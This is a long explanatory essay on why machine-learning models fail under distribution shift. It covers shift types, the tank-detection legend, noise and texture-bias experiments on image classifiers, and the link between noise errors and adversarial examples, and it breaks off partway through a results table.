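# Why machine-learning models fail on data unlike their training data, and whether the failures can be predicted

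## What "out of distribution" means, and where the folklore comes from

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples. To build one that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects photographs, labels each with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. These labelled photographs are the training data. The model then classifies photographs that nobody has labelled, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Practitioners commonly say that accuracy falls when a model works "out of distribution", meaning on data that differ from its training data. This rule of thumb is useful, but it doesn't specify how far accuracy falls, which differences lower it, or whether anyone could have predicted the drop.

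In statistics, a distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of an input x, such as a photograph, and its label y. These probabilities depend on the process that produces the examples, including the cameras, the places, and the people who choose what to photograph. Data are in distribution (ID) when they come from the process that produced the training data, and out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Strictly, ID and OOD describe the process rather than a single photograph, which could often have come from either process.

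A model can memorise its training data, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of how well it will do on new examples. Developers therefore shuffle the whole dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture slides *Robustness* (2025) call this the ideal scenario and add that it often fails in practice. Shuffling makes every held-out example a fresh draw from p, so the test score estimates accuracy on further draws from p. With 1,000 held-out examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the score will usually be within about one percentage point of the truth. If users instead give the model data from some other distribution q(x, y), this guarantee no longer holds, as Michel (2021) points out in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*. Accuracy under q may be lower, the same, or higher.

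A classifier's accuracy can be lower on data from a new source than on held-out data from the original source. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on a standard collection of internet newsgroup posts to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on a new set of 819 web pages on each subject, where chance is 50%. It had relied on features like message headers and authors' names, which identify the topic only within the newsgroups. A second version, trained after people had removed many of those features by hand, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out score would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

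### The ways data can shift

If q may differ from p in any way, no method can help. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which the photographs stay the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A classifier that had been perfect would get every photograph wrong, and the new photographs alone would not reveal why. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what they assume stays fixed. To do this, they split the joint distribution in one of two ways, as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), where the bar means "given".

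In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or kind, so their distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), but the correct label for any given input stays the same. An example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and used on cartoons.

In label shift, the class frequencies, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. This happens to a diagnostic model when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change.

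Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), so a label that was correct in the training data can be wrong for the same input in new data. For instance, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink.

In subpopulation shift, every group is present in the training data, but the proportions are different in use. For example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images may be trained mostly on images of the Americas and then used mostly on images of Africa.

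In the last of these cases, if the groups themselves stay the same inside, overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the new proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, reports a land-use model with 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. If nine in ten images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the model would score about 53%. With the proportions reversed, it would score about 35%, even though its accuracy in each region had not changed. A developer who knew the new proportions could calculate the second figure in advance from separate scores for the two regions, but not from the overall average alone.

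Distribution shifts also differ in where the shifted data come from. An experimenter makes a synthetic shift by altering existing data, for example by adding noise to photographs. A natural shift comes from collecting data at another place, time or source, as when ecologists use an animal-recognition model on images from camera traps that weren't in its training data. Synthetic shifts are easier to study because the experimenter changes only one thing and knows that the labels still hold. But Koh and colleagues note that a model that is robust to synthetic shifts may not be robust to natural ones.

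All of these are idealisations. Real shifts tend to mix them, and anyone who classifies a given case as covariate shift is making an assumption, which they have to justify with knowledge of how the data arose.

### The folklore, and a story about tanks

In spring 2020 Jacob Steinhardt gave a lecture on robustness and distribution shift in Data 102, a UC Berkeley course. One slide gives the common view as "Folklore: ML does poorly OOD", followed by the questions of why and when this happens and whether we can predict it. The slides cite as evidence Geirhos and colleagues (2018), who trained image classifiers on one kind of noise and tested them on another, and Ford and colleagues (2019), who related errors on noisy images to the distance of the nearest error. *Robustness and Distribution Shift* (Steinhardt, 2020), the written notes to the lecture, attributes the weakness to an assumption built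 into most systems that training and test data have the same distribution or nearly the same one.

Others were putting it more strongly at about the same time. In his 2020–21 lecture *Surprises in the Quest for Robust Machine Learning*, Percy Liang of Stanford described standard models as accurate on average but prone to degrade dramatically when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Zack Lipton, in *Robust Deep Learning Under Distribution Shift* (2020), added that such systems tend to fail silently, giving no warning when the inputs are unusual.

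The best-known example of a model failing out of distribution is a folk tale, which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of AI, printed in 1992. In their telling, the army trained an early neural network on pictures of woods, some empty and some with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network correctly sorted further pictures from the same two batches, but failed completely on new pictures taken in the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without. Researchers now use the word "shortcut" for a feature, like these shadows, that predicts the label in the training data but not in a new setting.

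The Dreyfus article gives no source and calls the episode a "legend". Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that Hubert Dreyfus's book, published the same year as the article, has nearly the same passage but doesn't call it a legend. The essayist Gwern gathered some twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they disagree on almost every detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version reverses the weather, with clouds over the tanks and sun on the empty forest. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said in 2011 that the two rolls of film were developed differently. In another version, the army drove its tanks in the morning and the photographer returned to an empty range after lunch. In others, the network must distinguish American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The textbook chapter that defines the types of shift also repeats the tale as fact,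 with the empty forest photographed in the early morning and the tanks at noon.

The versions of the story also differ in what they illustrate. In some, the network fails on held-out pictures from the original batch. That would be ordinary memorisation, which held-out tests are designed to catch, not distribution shift. The story illustrates distribution shift only in the versions where the network passes the held-out test and then fails on fresh pictures.

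The story may have some basis in fact. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on image processing in the early 1960s, wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that it came from a comment he had made about half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles. After a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the net had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked this.

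Gwern connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition system for aerial photographs in 1964. Neither that paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports, and the group's preliminary studies had already described a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image. Gwern suggests that people repeated a question as an anecdote until it was told as fact, and that nobody rebutted it because the work was secret. The link between Fredkin's meeting and this project is conjecture, and secrecy could also have hidden a real failure. But no document or witness has confirmed the story in half a century, so Gwern's verdict that it is "definitely not real as usually told" looks right.

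A more recent story, in which a neural network learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, has a real source that people misquote. Ribeiro and colleagues write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", using only 20 images, which they chose by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They wanted to test whether people would trust it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only 3 did. The study is therefore evidence about how easily people trust a bad model, not about how often bad models arise by accident.

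Such failures do arise by accident. The newsgroup classifier came from a dataset that researchers used in real work, and Thomas Dietterich has described how his classifier for insect photographs turned out to rely on bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens. Gwern nevertheless argues that the problem is less common and less serious than the legend suggests, because people who had many real disasters to cite would not keep repeating a fictional one. This is a fair criticism of the folklore, but it is based on what people happen to cite. Settling the question requires measuring how often these failures occur and how serious they are.

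### Why there is no single OOD score

A model's in-distribution accuracy is a single number, measured by testing the model on held-out data. Out-of-distribution accuracy has no single value, because "out of distribution" covers data from any process other than the one that produced the training data. Steinhardt makes this point in a set of slides and warns that a researcher who tests against only one kind of shift may build a model that handles only that kind. The slides then compare several models on variants of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. One variant adds noise and other corruptions, another is a newly collected test set, and a third contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects.

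| Model (accuracy, %) | Original | Corrupted | Re-collected | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 63.2 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 42.9 |
| SE-ResNet-152 | 78.7 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 40.9 |
| WSL (pre-trained on far more images) | 85.4 | 65.5 | 77.0 | 81.6 |

ResNet-50 loses 13 points of accuracy on one test set and 39 on another, so "its OOD accuracy" is meaningful only when the shift is specified. The ranking of models also depends on the shift. SE-ResNet-152 is more accurate than the plain ResNet-152 on corrupted images but less accurate on renditions. The model with the largest pre-training set loses very little accuracy on renditions, while the others lose about half of theirs.

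The spread is just as wide across tasks. In the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, a code-completion model falls from 75.4% to 67.9% on software projects it has not seen. A classifier of toxic comments averages 92.2% overall but gets only 56.0% on the demographic group where it does worst. All ten datasets show a drop, but this is not strong support for the folklore, because a substantial drop was required for inclusion. Koh and colleagues also list datasets they considered but left out because the shift did no appreciable harm, including ones for recognizing objects from cars in different locations and for classifying the sentiment of product reviews across product categories and years. The benchmark therefore shows that natural shifts can do real damage, but not how often they do.

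Even the size of a drop in performance depends on the comparison used to measure it. Koh and colleagues discuss a model that finds heads of wheat in field photographs, trained in Europe and tested in North America. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and dense wheat is harder for any model, including one trained in that region. If the North American fields happen to be harder, comparing the model's scores on the two continents overstates the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore test two models on the same North American images, one trained without any North American data and one trained with some. The models scored 49.6% and 63.3% respectively, so most readers would still attribute the drop to the shift in this case.

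### Three kinds of forecast

Whether anyone can predict these drops depends heavily on what the forecaster has in hand.

Knowing the model, its test scores and how its training data was produced can sometimes be enough to warn of failure, even without data from the new setting. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. The startup was warned that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly but that this would be worthless, since the groups also differed in age, hormones, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. That warning required no data from a clinic, though estimating the classifier's eventual accuracy would have been harder.

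A forecaster may instead have unlabelled data from the new setting, such as the new hospital's scans without the diagnoses. Researchers usually call estimating accuracy from such data performance prediction. Unlabelled data show how p(x) has changed but not how p(y | x) has, as in the example of the swapped cats and dogs, so every method of this kind needs an assumption about the shift. With that assumption, the calculation can be simple. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and was developed on a sample in which half were sick. Its accuracy on that sample is 85%. At a new clinic it flags 24% of patients. If label shift is the only change, the share s of sick patients must satisfy 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24, which gives s = 0.2 and an accuracy of 88%. The model is more accurate at the clinic than on the development sample, even though the clinic's data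 are out of distribution by any definition. But if the disease also presents differently at the clinic, the 88% estimate is wrong, and the unlabelled data may give no sign of the error.

Under covariate shift, the corresponding method is to weight each labelled example from the old setting by q(x)/p(x), which is how likely its input is in the new setting relative to the old. This fails when the new setting contains inputs that the old one never produced, because p(x) is zero for them and the weight would be infinite. For example, if the old setting contains only photographs, no reweighting can make them represent cartoons.

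Finally, the forecaster may have a few labelled examples from the new setting. Then no assumption about the type of shift is necessary, and the only limit is sample size. With 100 examples drawn at random, the estimate of accuracy will usually be within about five points. However, labels cost money and may come late or not at all, as when a diagnosis takes years to confirm. A compromise is to label data from some other new setting and hope that it resembles the one that matters. Koh and colleagues did this for their wildlife dataset, validating models on one set of unfamiliar cameras and testing them on another. Across their benchmark, such validation scores generally gave a good estimate of the final result, but the researchers had picked the shifts to be similar in kind.

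## Image classifiers trained on one kind of noise and tested on another

A person can't always judge by eye whether two shifts are similar in kind for a model. In experiments that Steinhardt's lecture cites, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise objects through one kind of random speckle, then tested them on another kind that looks much the same to people (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*).

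The shift is synthetic and close to pure covariate shift, since a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

### People and networks on the same images

The researchers first compared people with three networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which few people could name, so they grouped some of the categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. A network's score for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds. Random guessing among 16 categories is right 6.25% of the time.

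Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click a category. The brief glimpse and the noise patch limit how much the brain can reprocess an image. This makes the comparison with the networks fairer, since they pass each image through their layers only once. Three to six people took part in each of twelve experiments, for a total of 82,880 trials.

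Each experiment altered the images in a different way. Two changed only the colours, one by removing them and the other by swapping them for their opposites. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the image, kept only its fine detail (high-pass filtering), rotated it, or added random noise. Two altered the image's spatial frequencies, which are the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that make it up. One of these shifted the patterns' positions at random (phase noise), and the other set their strengths to the average across all images (power equalisation). The last three, called eidolons, scrambled the image in different ways.

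People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People had a small advantage at low contrast, on phase noise and on power equalisation, and a larger one on random noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and the eidolons. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, a later review by two of the researchers (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023), reports that all three networks were at chance at a noise level where people were still right 50–60% of the time. If anything, the design favoured the networks, because the test images came from ImageNet's training set and the networks had learned from the undistorted originals.

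The networks' answers also became concentrated in a few categories, which depended on the distortion. All 16 categories were equally common in the test, and people spread their answers fairly evenly over them even when the images were hard to make out. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle under strong noise, and answered "dog" and "bird" disproportionately often under phase noise. Geirhos and colleagues measured this concentration with the entropy of the answers, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that go to category i. The entropy is four bits when all 16 categories get equal shares, and zero when one category gets every answer.

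This drift could serve as a warning, because counting the network's answers doesn't require labels. Someone who knows that one image in sixteen shows a bottle, and sees the network answer "bottle" nearly every time, can tell that something is wrong. Without that knowledge the count is ambiguous, since a network working correctly on images from a bottling plant would also answer "bottle" nearly every time.

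### Training on the noise itself

The three networks had trained on clean photographs, so they may have failed only because they had not been trained on distorted ones. To test this, the researchers trained new networks from scratch, all versions of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. Nine of these were each trained on a single type of image. One was trained only on clean colour photographs, and each of the others on one distortion, including salt-and-pepper noise, which was new to the experiments.

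Networks trained on a single distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion, wherever human results were available. On other distortions, they did slightly better than networks trained on clean photographs in a few cases and worse in others. The results were worst between the two kinds of noise. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was near chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, so a network's high accuracy on the noise it had trained on did not predict its accuracy on the other.

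The two noises look similar but pose different problems, which suggests a reason for the failure. Both are applied to a grey image with its contrast cut to 30%, so every pixel starts between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Uniform noise adds a random amount between −w and w to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel black or white with probability p and leaves the rest alone. Under salt-and-pepper noise, every black or white pixel is noise and all the others are clean, so a network could do well by ignoring the black and white pixels and using the rest. That rule is useless under uniform noise, because almost no pixel is clean. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test whether their network had learned such a rule, so this explanation is a guess.

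Two more networks each trained on eight types of image, covering every type except one of the two noises. Both reached high accuracy on all eight but scored only about 11–14% on the noise left out, even though each had trained on the other noise. A network specialised in the missing noise scored over 70%.

Developers often add altered copies of images to the training data, a technique called augmentation, to make models more robust. These results show that augmentation can work very well for a distortion the developer has foreseen and still do almost nothing for one that looks similar. Nobody can train on every possible distortion, because the number is unlimited.

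Augmentation can still help with noise that a network wasn't trained on. A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), found that networks trained with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, did unusually well on uniform noise. SimCLR's augmentations are random crops and flips, colour changes and blur, with no added noise. Ordinary networks trained on labelled images with the same augmentations did just as well, so the improvement came from the augmentations rather than the learning method. Blur alone probably doesn't explain it, since the 2018 network that specialised in blur was near chance on uniform noise. But the study compared whole sets of augmentations, so it couldn't identify which ones mattered.

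The 2018 experiment also doesn't explain why the networks generalised so poorly. They had enough capacity, since a single ResNet-50 could handle eight types of image at once. But even when a network can represent a general solution, training won't necessarily produce one. The researchers tried only one architecture, one standard training procedure, and a dataset about a fifth the size of ImageNet, and any of these could be responsible.

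### Texture as a shortcut

The group next looked at the training data. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed that networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or skin, while people rely on shape. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, as are all the networks described so far.) Noise easily disrupts local texture but leaves an object's overall shape visible, so a reliance on texture would explain why noise harms networks so much.

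Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and on drawings of objects' edges, as this idea predicts. But networks might fail on such pictures simply because ImageNet contains nothing like them. The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They used only pictures of objects and textures that all four tested networks had classified correctly. They told people that there was no right answer and asked them to click on what they saw.

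When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

Training does little to make a network learn shape if texture is enough to do well. BagNets provide evidence that texture is nearly enough. These networks can only combine information from small patches of an image, so they can't use its overall layout. The researchers tested them on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, which they made by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the shapes but makes the textures useless as clues. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's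 five best guesses.

| Network (top-5 accuracy, %) | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33 × 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 9 × 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

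A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reaches 70.0% accuracy on photographs, but only 10.0% on stylised images, even after training on them. Texture is therefore a shortcut in the same sense as in the tank story. The ordinary ImageNet test can't reveal that a model relies on it, because the test photographs contain the same textures as the training data.

ResNet-50 learned to use shape when it was trained on stylised images, which required it. Its share of shape choices in the conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. The last column of the table makes this switch look easier than it was, because the networks trained on stylised images started from a version already trained on photographs.

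Training on stylised images improved ResNet-50's accuracy on distortions it had never seen, which the noise specialists' training had failed to do. The stylised version was more accurate than the ordinary one on every distortion tested except blur. Training on both photographs and stylised images lowered the error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, from 76.7 to 69.3.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the shift to shape. But repainting a million photographs also varies the training images a great deal, which might help for other reasons. Later evidence suggests that a preference for shape is not enough by itself. Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, also makes networks rely more on shape. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50s that had received different amounts of adversarial training.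 The network with the most had the strongest preference for shape, but it averaged 50.1% accuracy on altered images, compared with 54.5% for the network with none.

### The gap since 2018

That comparison was part of a much larger repeat of the human experiments, which covered 52 networks, 17 sets of altered images and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. Averaged over the 17 sets, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.9%. The best network, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and scored 82.9%, well above the human average. A vision transformer, a newer architecture, also scored higher than people after training on 14 million images.

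Training set size had the largest effect. It strongly predicted accuracy in a regression across the 52 networks, while architecture mattered only in combination with training set size. This partly answers the question the 2018 experiment left open, in favour of data.

The best networks now beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. Texture is missing, misleading or blurred in all five, which fits the texture explanation well. Wichmann and Geirhos add that none of the 52 networks came close to human performance on blurred photographs.

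The claim that networks overtook people needs two caveats. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time. It is also less clear that the altered images were out of distribution for the networks with the most training data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a smaller shift between training and test images, rather than a better ability to handle such shifts.

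Two observers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The researchers measured agreement beyond chance as (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so two such observers who agreed on 84% of images would score (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Compared with people, ResNet-50 scored 0.208 and CLIP scored 0.281, the highest of the networks but about half of what people score against one another. Noisy Student was the most accurate network, but its errors were less like people's than ResNet-50's were, with a score of 0.169.

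The networks agreed with each other far more, and the training data seem to be the main reason. On sketches, ResNet-50's agreement score was 0.74 with VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same photographs, and only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. On stylised test images the scores were 0.56 and 0.09, but on silhouettes the two scores were nearly equal.

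Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, used the 2018 data to compare the direction of people's and networks' mistakes, for instance whether cats are mistaken for dogs more often than dogs are for cats. People had some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%, but where an imbalance existed, it was more than three times as large for networks. The networks' errors were concentrated in a few categories, and the most common one changed with the distortion much more than it did for people. ResNet-152's overuse of "bottle" was one example of this pattern.

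Training on distortions removed the strong imbalances in some networks, but it didn't spread their errors as widely and thinly as people's. Part of the remaining difference may be that these networks made fewer errors and so confused fewer pairs of categories, although Caglar and colleagues report that the concentration of errors persists when they control for accuracy. They also found it in 15 newer systems, but these include CLIP and other networks from the 2021 comparison, so the finding doesn't establish how the vision models of 2026 would do.

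### Whether people have simply had more practice

All these comparisons may be unfair because people have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and dirty windows. The altered images may therefore have been out of distribution for the networks but not for the people.

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2018. They granted that people meet many distortions, but replied that nobody had met many of the exact ones used in the laboratory. They argued that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects through it. Their reply is stronger for eidolons, which hardly anyone has seen outside a laboratory, than for blur, which short-sighted people know well, or 90-degree rotation, which anyone who has lain on their side has seen.

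Practice alone would make people's advantage largest on the most familiar distortions, and the 2018 results only partly fit that pattern. As expected, the advantage was large on blur and rotation, and small on phase noise and power equalisation, which are unfamiliar. But it was also large on the eidolons and high-pass images, which are unfamiliar too, and small at low contrast, which is familiar from fog.

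The 2021 results give the objection more support. Many networks that had seen 14 million images or more came close to human accuracy, so wide experience can evidently produce much of the robustness that had seemed unique to people. Against the objection, Wichmann and Geirhos cite experiments by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learning to classify new objects relied on shape, even though texture was the better clue, and networks did not. People therefore seem to bring a preference for shape to the task rather than just learning whatever predicts the label. But that preference could come from a lifetime of looking at things, so the experiments don't rule the objection out.

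The objection limits what the human results can prove about generalisation. It doesn't affect the finding that networks trained on one noise failed on the other, because that experiment compares networks only with other networks, and the researchers knew exactly which distortions each network had seen.

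## Noise, image compression and the distance to the nearest error

An image classifier can fail when random noise is added to an image. Researchers can also search for a small change that fools it, and the altered image, called an adversarial example, may look identical to the original. Separate groups of researchers worked on the two problems, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that they are one problem. They claimed that if a network makes even occasional mistakes on noisy copies of an image, we should expect to find a mistake very close to the image itself. Researchers could then use the error rate on noisy images, which is easy to measure, to predict a weakness that is hard to measure directly.

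In their argument, each image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the space has 3,072 dimensions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their points.

The error set E contains every point that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the classifier's accuracy on a corrupted distribution q, which is the probability that an image drawn from q falls outside E, P(x ∉ E). Adversarial robustness is the probability that an image drawn from the original distribution p is more than some distance ε from the nearest error, P(d(x, E) > ε). Ford and colleagues assume throughout that the corruption doesn't change the correct label.

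### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. The classifier gives an image x the score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the score. The boundary between the classes is flat, and the error set for noisy copies of an image is everything on the far side of it.

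Take a correctly classified image x₀ with a positive score, and scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The score is then equal to the distance d from x₀ to the boundary. Now add Gaussian noise z, which changes each pixel value by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The score becomes d + w·z. The term w·z also follows a bell curve, with mean zero and variance σ²Σwᵢ² = σ². The classifier makes an error when w·z is below −d, and the probability of this is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

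d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The formula for this distance doesn't include the number of dimensions n, but the noise typically moves the image by σ√n. In three dimensions that is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

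The gap is so large because the noise spreads over 3,072 directions and only one of them affects the score. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original but has moved only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. Someone who knows that direction can move straight to the boundary, so a 1% error rate on plainly visible noise implies that a change far too small to notice will also fool the classifier.

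### How closely real networks follow the formula

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. In tests of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction for most images. The search can miss nearer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits.

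One of their examples is a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and their search found one at 0.189. Their search for an error of any kind found one at only 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat too, the network would get about 38% of the noisy copies wrong. Ford and colleagues don't give the total error rate for this image, so the example can't confirm the formula for the nearest error of any kind.

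The formula was least accurate for adversarially trained networks, whose nearest errors were further away than it predicts. The clearest exception was a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these images is black or white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other, as this one appears to do. It resists small changes but is less accurate than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise. In Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When a fifth of the pixels were corrupted, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Rounding makes the network's response to a change far from linear, so the formula doesn't apply.

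Because noise and adversarial examples are linked, researchers can also use noise as a simple test of proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These had seemed to work only because they stopped the usual search methods from finding errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them with noise would have given researchers reason to doubt them much earlier. However, the MNIST network would fail the same test even though its resistance to small changes is real, so a failure is reason to doubt a defence but doesn't prove that it is ineffective.

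### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies a related result for every classifier, however curved its boundary. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to an image and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before, and the median distance equals it when the boundary is flat.

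The isoperimetric inequality gets its name from an older problem, which asks what shape of land needs the least fence for a given area. The answer is a circle. In Gaussian noise, the equivalent of the circle is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all error sets with the same probability, a half-space puts the fewest noisy images within a given distance of an error.

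The theorem covers distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. A hypothetical CIFAR-10 classifier might be right about every point within 5.7 of a photograph and wrong about every point beyond. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies are between 5.3 and 5.8 away, and about 1% are beyond 5.7, so the classifier has a 1% error rate on them. Its noisy images are close to errors, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph is 5.7 away from the nearest error, not 0.23. The mathematics doesn't rule out such a classifier, so the claim about clean images depends on the measurements, which show that real networks don't behave this way.

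For noisy images, the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the theoretical limit on the distance to the nearest error. That distance can only grow if the networks make fewer errors in noise. Even in very strong noise (σ = 0.6), a distance of 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Training on noise leaves error rates far higher than that. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise. The new images were in distribution, so many of the errors in noise aren't caused by distribution shift.

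### Two copies of the same benchmark

Ford and colleagues also tested their networks on other kinds of corruption, using two benchmarks by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as lower contrast and pixelation. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

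The public version of ImageNet-C is a set of JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding detail people hardly notice. Researchers can avoid this compression by running the corruption code and passing the result directly to the network. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise both ways. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they applied the noise directly and 10% accurate on the JPEG files. In one example, compression changed the network's label from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52% confidence, though people find it hard to see any difference between the two images.

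The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities. The JPEG figures for fog and contrast are averages of the five separate results that Ford and colleagues report.

| Corruption (accuracy, %) | Ordinary network, applied directly | Noise-trained network, applied directly | Ordinary network, JPEG files | Noise-trained network, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
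| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
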